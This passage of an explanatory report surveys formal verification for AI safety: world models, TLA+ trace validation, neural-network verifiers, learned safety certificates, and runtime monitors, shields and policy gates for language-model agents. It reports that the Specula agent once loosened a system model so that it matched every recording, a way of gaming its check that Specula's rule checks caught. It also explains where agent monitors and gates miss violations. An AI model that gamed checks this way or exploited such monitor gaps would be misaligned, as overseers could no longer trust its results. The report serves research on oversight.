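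In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropists to build Scientist AI. Its designers never train the central component, the Predictor, to act or to please a user, because they think such training gives a system goals of its own (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*). In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical framework for the system's safety, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The same month, Nvidia provided computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale, and in September Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero to develop the system. The first product is to be a guardrail that fits onto other companies' models, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

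### Leaving people's choices open

None of these methods is likely to predict what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A nondeterministic model avoids this problem by leaving each person's choice open, without assigning probabilities to the options.

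A plan then passes only if it meets the limit under the worst combination of choices. Suppose that one driver in nine is distracted. A fast crossing has a collision probability of 0.001 if the driver is attentive and 0.01 if not, averaging the 0.002 in the original model. For a slow crossing, the probabilities are 0.00025 and 0.0025, averaging 0.0005. If the model doesn't specify whether each driver is distracted, the proof must allow for three distracted drivers in a row. Even with three slow crossings, the collision probability is then 1 − 0.9975³ = 0.0075, more than twice the limit, so no plan passes and the robot stays in the depot.

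In return, a guarantee that can be proved will still hold if people's habits change, for example if drivers become careless around robots, as long as they are no worse than the distracted drivers in the model. To let the robot leave the depot, the modellers could add an assumption, such as that at most one of the three drivers is distracted. Three slow crossings then give 0.002999, just within the limit. But somebody has to defend that assumption, and on some mornings it will be false. Models almost always need some restriction like this, because a model that lets people do anything includes pedestrians who run into the robot on purpose.

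### Comparing a model with recorded behaviour

The best evidence on whether models match the systems they describe comes from software, where a computer can record everything that happens. Engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use the language TLA+ to model systems in which many programs or machines work at once. A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values and the actions that may change them. A program called a model checker then searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks a rule.

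*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check such a model against the real program, a method called trace validation. An engineer adds code to the program to log each action the model describes, such as sending a message. After the program runs, the model checker searches for a path through the model that matches the log step by step. If the log omits some variables, the checker tries possible values for them. If no path matches, the model, the program or the logging is wrong. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they tried, including serious bugs that ordinary quality checks had missed.

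When trace validation finds that a log matches the model, this shows only that the model allows what the program did in that run. A model that allowed everything would match every log. For a safety proof, allowing too much is less dangerous than leaving out real behaviour, because it produces false alarms, while an omission can produce a proof that does not hold for the system. Trace validation catches omissions only if the missing behaviour occurs in a recorded run.

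It also takes work. ahelwer.ca's *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes, from a practitioner's point of view, how much effort goes into processing the logs and how hard it is to decide when the program should write to them.

### How well do AI systems model real software?

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used trace validation to grade TLA+ models that AI wrote from the code of real systems. Software checks whether each model is grammatical and runs, how many of the code's actions it reproduces correctly (its conformance), and how many known rules about the system hold in it. The language models of 2025 did well on a spinlock, about 200 lines of code that stop two processes from using the same thing at once. On Etcd Raft, about 2,200 lines that keep copies of a log identical on several servers, the best conformance score among the results the paper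 highlights was 15%.

The team repeated the test with newer language models and reported the results in May 2026 on the blog of SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers. Grammar was nearly perfect, but conformance averaged about 46%, and only 41% of the rules held. Many of the formal models looked like textbook descriptions of a protocol rather than descriptions of the code. When the team earlier asked Claude to model Etcd, Claude reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

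ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting. In the real code, a server that receives a message from a later round of voting first moves its own counter to that round and then handles the message. The model of ZooKeeper that Claude Sonnet wrote rejected such messages, so it left out something that happens in every election. A guarantee proved from that model would not have covered the states that follow when a server handles them.

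Language models given only a plain-language description did even worse, though on a different test. AI4FM, a university research project, tested 30 models on 205 TLA+ specifications, and the best got 8.6% right.

AI agents that can run tools and correct their own work have since improved on these figures. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a plain coding agent on five systems, and its models reached 70% conformance. Their own agent, also called Specula, reached 100%. It adds the logging, runs trace validation and repairs the model until it matches the traces. Across 48 systems it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57, whereas the same team had needed months to write such models by hand.

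Specula needed a defence against cheating, because an agent that must make a model match recordings of a system can loosen the model until it does. In one case, the agent let a server always overwrite the end of its log. This matched every recording, but it would also have allowed a late message to erase data the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught this because it also checks each repaired model against rules the system should obey.

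That check carries its own risk, because an agent that repairs the model whenever a rule fails could remove a real bug from it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents often struggle to tell a wrong model from a real bug. If an agent mistakes a bug for a modelling error, trace validation should reject the altered model, but only if some recording contains the buggy behaviour. The researchers offer no formal guarantee that the models match the code, even at 100%.

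Specula also had the source code and could rerun each system as often as needed. People who model a street have neither advantage. They could compare recorded robot trips with a traffic model in much the same way, but a matching trip shows only that the model allows what happened, not that its probabilities are right. To find out whether the collision probability of a fast crossing is 0.002 or 0.004, somebody would have to let robots make, say, 5,000 fast crossings and see whether about 10 or about 20 collisions occurred.

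## How can a system that contains a neural network be checked?

Somebody still has to check the system against the specification and the world model. Checking the delivery robot's eight plans took only a few multiplications, because people had written down every plan and its risk. A robot that steers with a neural network has no such list. Its behaviour comes from a formula with thousands or even billions of numbers, which a training program adjusted until the robot performed well, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the robot will do next.

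### From spot checks to sound bounds

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. At Levels 6 to 8, the verifier samples cases in a way that would cover all of them if it ran forever. Only Levels 9 and 10 give a sound bound.

| Level | What the verifier does | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | The makers trust their design |
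| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Engineers try some trips that come to mind |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every robot maker runs the same 200 trips |
| 3 | Tests with randomly chosen details | A simulator varies the weather and the traffic |
| 4 | An automated search for failures from outside | A program keeps changing the traffic to provoke a collision |
| 5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states | The program also tries to activate parts of the robot's network that earlier trips left idle |
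| 6 | Sampling that would cover every case in unlimited time | The simulator would eventually produce every possible trip |
| 7 | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest | The simulator begins with icy roads and heavy traffic |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains after a finite time | After a week, the uncovered trips have a combined probability of at most 2% |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A proof puts the collision probability at 0.003 or less |
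| 10 | A sound bound with a proof that people can read | The makers publish the multiplication for three crossings |

Levels 6 and 7 guarantee nothing about a search that has run for only a week, so Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. Even at Level 8, if the search in the table has found no collisions, the collision probability could still be 0.02, almost seven times the robot's limit. Level 10 is less necessary than it looks, since a program can check the proof.

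### The worst case in a Markov decision process

Probabilistic model checking reaches Level 9 for systems that people can describe as a list of states. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which each state offers one or more actions and each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. The actions can stand for the robot's choices or for the choices of people whose behaviour the model leaves open. A program called a model checker then computes the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state, whichever way the open choices go. For each state s, this probability v(s) satisfies

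v(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value is 1 in bad states and 0 in states from which no bad state is reachable. The model checker can start with 0 everywhere else and apply the equation again and again, and the values climb towards the answer.

Suppose the delivery robot waits at a kerb until a driver stops for it, then crosses with a collision probability of 0.0005. Each time a driver doesn't stop, the robot waits for the next car, with a 0.0001 chance that something hits it in the meantime. The model leaves each driver's choice open. Although crossing is five times as risky as waiting for one car, the worst case is that no driver ever stops, because the robot then waits forever and something eventually hits it. The worst-case collision probability, v, satisfies v = max(0.0005, 0.0001 + 0.9999 × v), and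 the only solution is v = 1.

The makers could fix this by sending the robot safely back to the depot once ten cars have passed. In the new worst case, nine drivers go past and the tenth stops, which gives 1 − 0.9999⁹ × 0.9995 = 0.0014.

A model checker can also get this example wrong by stopping too early. In the version without the ten-car rule, the values climb from 0 to 0.0005, then 0.0006, then 0.0007. A tool that stops when a round changes the answer by less than 0.001 would immediately report 0.0005, even though the robot is certain to be hit. To be sound, a tool also has to compute estimates that approach the answer from above, and stop only when the upper and lower estimates are close together.

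The main limit is the number of states. Twenty pedestrians who can each stand in 100 places give 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, combinations, even before the model includes camera images. Checking a neural network therefore requires methods that handle whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Pushing ranges through a network

Most of the networks that people have verified alternate two operations. They add up weighted inputs, and they apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network of this kind is

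y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Can anyone prove that y never exceeds 1.5?

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at most 2, but this bound is too loose to settle the question. It is loose because the method calculates the range of each term separately, even though both depend on x₂. The first term reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1.

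The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the first term is still at most 1 but the second is at most 0.5. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1. The sum is at most 1.5 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the proof is complete.

The true maximum of y is 1. Cutting the range of x₂ into n equal slices gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, which is 1.1 for ten slices and never reaches exactly 1. Splitting on what a neuron does works better. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first ReLU leaves its input unchanged and y = x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise the first ReLU gives zero and y = x₂. In both cases y is at most 1. This needs algebra as well as intervals, because the verifier has to cancel the x₂ terms.

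Modern tools use straight-line bounds instead of intervals, which gives part of this benefit without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore y is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is never more than 1.5, so one pass proves the property.

All these bounds are sound, but when they fail to prove a property, it may still be true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods "can make stupid mistakes" when their approximations are too coarse. Splitting the problem into more cases fixes this but can take much more computation. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neurons that are on and off, although many neurons never switch within the range in question and need no split. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the general problem is NP-hard,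 meaning that no known method is fast on every large network, and that tools for large networks usually can't guarantee an answer.

### What the tools can handle

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. A network receives five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. At first, answering a query took between seconds and days, and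 some runs never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties held in 139 cases and were false in 47. These properties concern only the advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a world model.

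Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on some of the problems.

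| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | Scores obey a rule across a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predictions respond sensibly to changed sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photo labelling (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels leave the label alone | 18 | 0 | 0 |
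| Photo labelling (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | A change of one brightness step in any pixels leaves the label alone | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | A change of 1 to 15 brightness steps leaves the label alone | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, the largest network there, but the winner still failed on 77 queries about them. These transformers had only two or three layers because the people who set the problem had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, multiplies varying quantities together, and bounds on such products quickly become loose.

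The photo results are also narrow because each proof covers only one photo and its near copies. Eighteen proofs about VGG16 don't establish anything about a nineteenth photo. The traffic-sign result is more discouraging for car makers, because no tool proved any of the 45 queries.

Some newer queries compare several runs of a network, like the hyperproperty about the delivery robot and the inspector. A new version of the competition's input language lets one query refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. Queries can therefore express monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity queries in a set about ACAS Xu networks.

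### The price of being provable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six networks from recent work that were trained this way, some of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. When trained to resist changes of two brightness steps, the standard-sized network labelled 83.5% of photos correctly, and the winner's tool proved for 66.0% that such changes could not alter the label. For eight steps, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of these photos correctly, so few people would give up that much accuracy for a proof about slightly altered pixels.

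Another approach is to design the network so that its scores can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance d never changes any score by more than L × d. Suppose L is 1 and the correct label leads by 0.6. A change of size d can lower the leading score by at most d and raise another by at most d, so the lead shrinks by at most 2d, and no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label. Once the scores are known, checking this takes one subtraction and one division.

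*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled the method to image networks with billions of parameters, using layers that preserve distances. These networks are far larger than any in the competition, but the certificate covers only this one kind of property. The method also doesn't carry over easily to ordinary transformers, because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

The closest results for language models apply to small parts of old models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about how attention behaves on one input and tries to prove that they hold for all nearby inputs. In the second layer of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, its method certified 47.9% of 480 queries of one type, compared with 0.2% for the method behind α,β-CROWN. The queries came from only five samples of text, the permitted changes to the input were tiny, and none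 of the certificates covers the text that the whole model produces.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs that can have bugs, and they belong to the trusted base. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

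People usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of them, but the people who chose the photos had already removed those for which a standard attack found a counterexample. A faulty verifier could therefore easily go undetected there. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

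Rounding causes a subtler disagreement. Many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step. On 50 queries about cruise control, the winner proved 34 and two other tools refuted 17, a total of 51, so at least one property was both "proved" and "refuted". The organisers penalised neither side, most likely because their rules tolerate counterexamples that miss by less than 0.0001. A safety engineer would want to prove the property with some margin.

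In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply a checkable proof with each positive answer.

### Certificates for systems that keep moving

The checks described so far cover a single run of the network. A robot's controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Following every possible path gets harder with each step because the bounds grow looser. Control engineers often avoid this by finding a function V that assigns a number to each state and checking how V changes in a single step.

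A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If engineers find one, the system settles at the target under mild technical conditions. A barrier function is at most zero wherever the system may start and positive in every unsafe state, and no step raises it from zero or below to a positive value. If engineers find one, the system never becomes unsafe.

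When chance plays a part, an absolute guarantee is often out of reach, and engineers use a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises in expectation. Suppose that V

- is never negative,
- is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and
- never rises, on average, from one step to the next.

Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start.

To prove this, suppose each run stops when it first becomes unsafe, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The average of V can't rise above its starting value. Runs that became unsafe have a V of at least 1, and the others have a V of at least 0, so the average is at least p. Therefore p can't be larger than V at the start. The bound has no time limit, so it covers a robot that runs for years.

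Finding V is the hard part, and machine learning helps with it. A neural network provides a candidate V, and a checker looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the trainer adds that state to the training data and tries again.

For example, the delivery robot skids on an icy pavement with five strips. In strip 0 it has regained its grip and the skid is over, while strip 4 is the road. In each strip between them, it slides one strip towards the road with probability 0.1 and one strip back with probability 0.9. The loop might run like this:

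| Round | V in strips 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 1 | Fails in strip 3, where the average next value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, above 0.05 |
| 2 | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.11, 1 | Fails in strip 2, where the average next value is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0119, above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0, 0.002, 0.013, 0.112, 1 | Holds in every strip |

If the skid begins in strip 2, the third V proves that the robot ends up in the road with a probability of at most 0.013, and the exact probability is 0.0122. Checking the certificate takes three short sums. The simpler values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 also meet the conditions, but they give a bound of 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. Training therefore has to lower V in the starting strip as well as meet the conditions.

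### Experiments with learned certificates

A real robot has too many states to check one by one. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If the solver finds a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions, training resumes with that state included. If it establishes that no such state exists, the result is as good as a proof by hand. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) extends the loop to barrier functions, including those for systems that switch between modes. The loop may run for a long time without finding a certificate, even if the system is safe.

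Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the method to systems with randomness. Their certificate proves that a controller reaches its target and avoids unsafe states with at least a chosen probability, however long that takes. The method can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one, or adjust one that fails. They tested it on three control tasks.

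A single certificate may not work for a long task. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits the task into stages, trains a controller and a certificate for each, and combines the probabilities. If three stages each succeed with a probability of at least 0.99, the whole task succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99³, or about 0.970, provided each certificate covers every state in which the previous stage may end. Some complex tasks in the paper's experiments required this splitting. With ten such stages, the guarantee would fall to about 0.904, so each stage needs a much stronger bound than the whole task. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider splitting a proof into parts crucial for larger AI systems, though they note that some parts have no formal specification of their own.

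These systems are still small. The 2026 competition included control problems with two to six state variables and certificate networks of up to about 4,000 parameters. One set of problems tested the stability of a simulated drone, and two tools settled all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The drone's motion in those queries came from another small network trained to imitate the physics, so the proofs hold for that network's approximation of the motion.

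Learned certificates have been most competitive in checking computer chips, where the designers know exactly how the system behaves. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) start from a requirement in linear temporal logic and build an automaton, a small machine that detects violations. A run violates the requirement only if the automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often. They train a network on random runs of the chip design to produce a number that falls whenever the automaton leaves a marked state and never rises otherwise. This number can't fall forever, so no run can visit the marked states infinitely often, and the requirement holds. Turing used the same idea in his proof about his factorial routine.

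A solver checks how the number behaves for every possible single step of the chip, and sends any counterexample back for more training. On 194 standard tasks, for any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv, another academic tool, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. The network is part of the proof, not part of the chip. If training goes badly, the engineers may get no proof, but they won't get a false one as long as the solver is correct.

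### Why "gives no harmful advice" is not on the list

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model gives no harmful advice, and faster verifiers alone would not make such a proof possible. The properties above are all inequalities between numbers or statements about well-defined states, but no formula separates harmful advice from harmless advice. Whether advice does harm also depends on who follows it and how.

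*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing formula with an oracle, a procedure that labels each response as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a human moderator. In most of the paper's experiments, it was a list of three terms. Such a list misses dangerous answers that avoid all three terms and flags warnings that mention any of them.

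Even with an oracle, there are far too many possible responses to check each one. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time and chooses each at random from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible responses of 128 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues treat these responses as branches of a tree and search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find gives a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, because any they missed can only add to the total. This bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and theirs is only statistical.

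In one experiment, on a model with 3 billion parameters, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 0.0000006 and the upper bound, at 95% confidence, was 0.049. The upper bound was therefore about 80,000 times as large as the lower. More samples would narrow the range, but pushing the upper bound below one in a million by the same method would take about 3.7 million responses, none of them harmful. Even then, the guarantee would cover only one prompt, not rephrased versions of it.

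The closest thing that tools do verify is a filter. One of the competition's problems uses two small networks that sort sentences, one concerning harmful medical advice and the other recognising when a person asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The people who set the problem reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the filter puts everything in the box in the right category. Of 1,080 queries, the best tools proved 418 and refuted 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box contains many points that no wording produces. A new rewording may also fall outside the box. Each filter has about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that turns the sentences into numbers.

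## Can an AI agent be held to a specification while it runs?

Checking an action before an agent takes it involves only the current situation, while a proof about a neural network has to cover every input the network could receive. The difficulty of the check depends on the rule and the world model, and hardly at all on the size of the network. For example, a few lines of code can enforce a speed limit of 6 km/h by comparing each command with the limit, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. This works only if every action passes through the check before it takes effect, and if the check has accurate information about the situation.

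### Monitors

A runtime monitor compares a system's behaviour with a specification while the system operates. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe one for requirements in linear temporal logic. It repeats four steps:

1. The system receives an input and produces an output.
2. A labeller works out which basic facts are now true, such as "an order has arrived".
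3. The monitor rewrites the formula to express what still has to happen for the requirement to hold.
4. It reports "violated" if the rewritten formula is false, "satisfied" if it is true, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

One of the delivery robot's rules is that every order eventually leads to a delivery. After an order, the monitor rewrites this rule as "eventually a delivery, and the original rule from now on". Once the parcel arrives, only the original rule remains. Because "eventually" has no deadline, the monitor can never report a violation unless engineers add a time limit. By contrast, the monitor can detect a violation of "the robot never collides", but it can never confirm that the rule has been satisfied.

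### Shields

A shield sits between the agent and its controls and blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them, whereas a monitor that only reports would record a collision after it had happened. Engineers first use the world model to compute a safe set, the states from which the system can still meet the requirement whatever its surroundings do. When the agent proposes an action, the shield checks every state the action could lead to. The action goes ahead only if all of those states are in the safe set; otherwise the agent has to choose another. Every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action, so the agent always has a safe action available as long as the world behaves like the model.

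When the limit is on probability, the shield must also keep a running total of the risk. Suppose the robot has planned one fast crossing and proposes a second. Even if the third is slow, the collision probability for the trip would be 0.0045, above the limit of 0.003. The shield therefore allows only slow crossings after the first, which keeps the trip's collision probability at 0.002998.

The tally must include roads the robot has already crossed safely. If the shield counted only the roads ahead, it would allow a fast first crossing. At the second kerb, a fast crossing followed by a slow one would carry a risk of 0.0025, and at the third kerb a fast crossing would carry a risk of 0.002. Both figures are below the limit, so the shield would allow three fast crossings in a row, for a total collision probability of 0.006.

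The shield also has whatever gaps the model has. If a closed road forces a fourth crossing, even a slow one raises the total to 0.0035, which leaves no action the shield can allow.

### A backup controller

Computing the whole safe set is hard for a machine with many continuously varying quantities, so control engineers often use a simpler arrangement. A main controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller, which engineers verify, does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. Before each action by the main controller, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. The action goes ahead if it could; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

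The safety proof works one step at a time. The backup controller can keep the system safe at the start, and the main controller may act only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. So the backup can always keep the system safe, and nobody has to prove anything about the main controller.

For example, the robot must stop before the kerb. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks. The main controller may therefore keep driving only while the kerb is at least 1.275 metres away. This proof assumes that the brakes work that well on wet leaves, that the distance reading is correct, and that stopping is safe, which is true at a kerb but not in the middle of a road.

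### Written policies as rules for tool calls

Language-model agents act mostly by calling tools, which are programs that look up a booking, issue a refund or send a payment. A tool call consists of a name and some values, so software can check it far more easily than advice written in prose.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforces company policies on AI agents. A language model drafts logical rules from the written policy, and people check them. One airline rule is that the agent may cancel a reservation only if an earlier tool call has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown on it. The agent then writes a plan, and a program verifier called Dafny checks that on every path through the plan, each call receives valid values, the plan cannot get stuck and the policy is obeyed. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call as it comes and blocks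 any that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent how to continue, a little like a backup controller, although the agent can ignore it.

In tests with 207 tasks and four language models, the agents never broke a formal rule, and on average they completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative methods. The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor blocks anything that breaks the formal rules, and He and colleagues scored the agents against those same rules. If the translation of the policy into formal rules left out part of the policy, neither the monitor nor the score would reveal the omission.

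*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model extracts the rules once, and simple checks repair or discard any that cannot work. For example, one rule required users to log in before any action, which blocked the login tools themselves. A gate then allows or blocks each tool call within microseconds, without a prover or a language model. It relies on tool results and what the user wrote, never on the agent's own claims.

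Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests under a written policy. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to refuse, and others require it to make the right change to a database. The gate cut the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. They counted violations against a separate reference version of the rules, so these figures can include violations that the gate's own rules miss. The number of airline calls that obeyed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 to 113, which suggests that the gate mostly removed calls that broke it.

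*interwhen* (2026) adds a proof, in the proof language Lean, that the code for each check matches its formal rule. People then only need to compare the formal rules with the policy.

### When a language model supplies the facts

A rule against refunds above a certain amount is easy to enforce because the amount is in the tool call, but a rule like "Greet the customer warmly before asking for details" requires somebody to decide whether a greeting was warm. In most of their auditing tests, Alamdari and colleagues used a language model as the labeller, which makes these judgements, and left the reasoning about time to the monitor. They prove that a report of "violated" means that no continuation can satisfy the formula, and a report of "satisfied" means that none can violate it, but this guarantee requires a perfect labeller.

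Small language models that only labelled events and left the judging to the monitor still found violations more reliably than much larger models that judged the whole record themselves. Without the monitor, smaller models had trouble recognising "A happens and later B happens" even when the two events were only about ten steps apart.

The team also simulated how an agent might continue over the next three steps, and intervened if a violation looked likely. In one version, a "safer" model took over, as a backup controller would, but nobody had verified it. It was the same language model, instructed only to obey the rules. For every agent and task, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations.

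In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) leave the whole verdict to a language model. They focus on systems with too many rules to formalise quickly. They estimate, for instance, that New York City's chatbot for small businesses was subject to about 2,100 legal provisions. Their 4-billion-parameter model reads a conversation once, then answers many questions about it in parallel, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" Each answer is yes, no or not applicable.

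They trained the model further for each kind of test and measured how it handled violations.

| Test | Violations caught | Violations approved | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, three regulations seen in training (920 checks) | 87.4% | 5.6% | 83.8% |
| Invented conversations, partly under regulations not seen in training (951 checks) | 73.0% | 11.1% | 76.7% |
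| Real calls about insurance benefits (417 checks) | 75.1% | 19.4% | 82.4% |
| Dialogues with about 14 rules each (543 dialogues) | 94.9% | 5.1% | 83.1% |

In the first three tests, the model marked the remaining violations "not applicable". The model is fast enough, checking 1,000 criteria against about 4,000 tokens of text in 1.81 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor, but its errors are harder to deal with. On the real calls, it was usually confident when it approved a violation, so asking people to review its least certain verdicts caught few of these errors. Pitis and colleagues recommend the model for monitoring and for passing cases to a stronger judge, but not for enforcement on its own.

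The systems differ in how much they prove and how much they leave to judgement.

| System | What software establishes exactly | What a model or a person judges |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Whether each call obeys the formal rules, and whether the plan does when verification succeeds | Whether the formal rules match the policy |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether each call obeys the extracted rules | Whether those rules match the policy |
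| Alamdari and colleagues | Whether the labelled events break the formula | Whether each event happened, and whether the formula matches the requirement |
| Pitis and colleagues | Nothing about compliance | Every verdict |

### No rulebook covers every safe program

Many agents also write and run programs, and a gatekeeper may have to decide from the code alone whether to let a program start. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies what such a gatekeeper can achieve when programs can express any computation and have no time limit. Every approval or refusal needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The requirement may be that the program never performs a forbidden operation (safety), that its published output does not depend on a secret bit (confidentiality), or that it eventually answers every input (response).

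A set of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and no others, though it may run forever on programs outside the set. Checkable rulebooks describe exactly the confirmable sets.

**Theorem 1.** The unsafe programs are confirmable but undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it is unsafe. The safe programs are not confirmable. For confidentiality and response, neither the compliant nor the violating programs are confirmable.

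The proof for safety turns any program M into a new program that runs M and performs the forbidden operation if M stops. The new program is safe exactly if M never stops. A rulebook that certified all safe programs and no others would therefore give a way to confirm that a program runs forever, for every program that does, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the forbidden operation. The proofs for confidentiality and response also build programs whose compliance depends on whether M stops.

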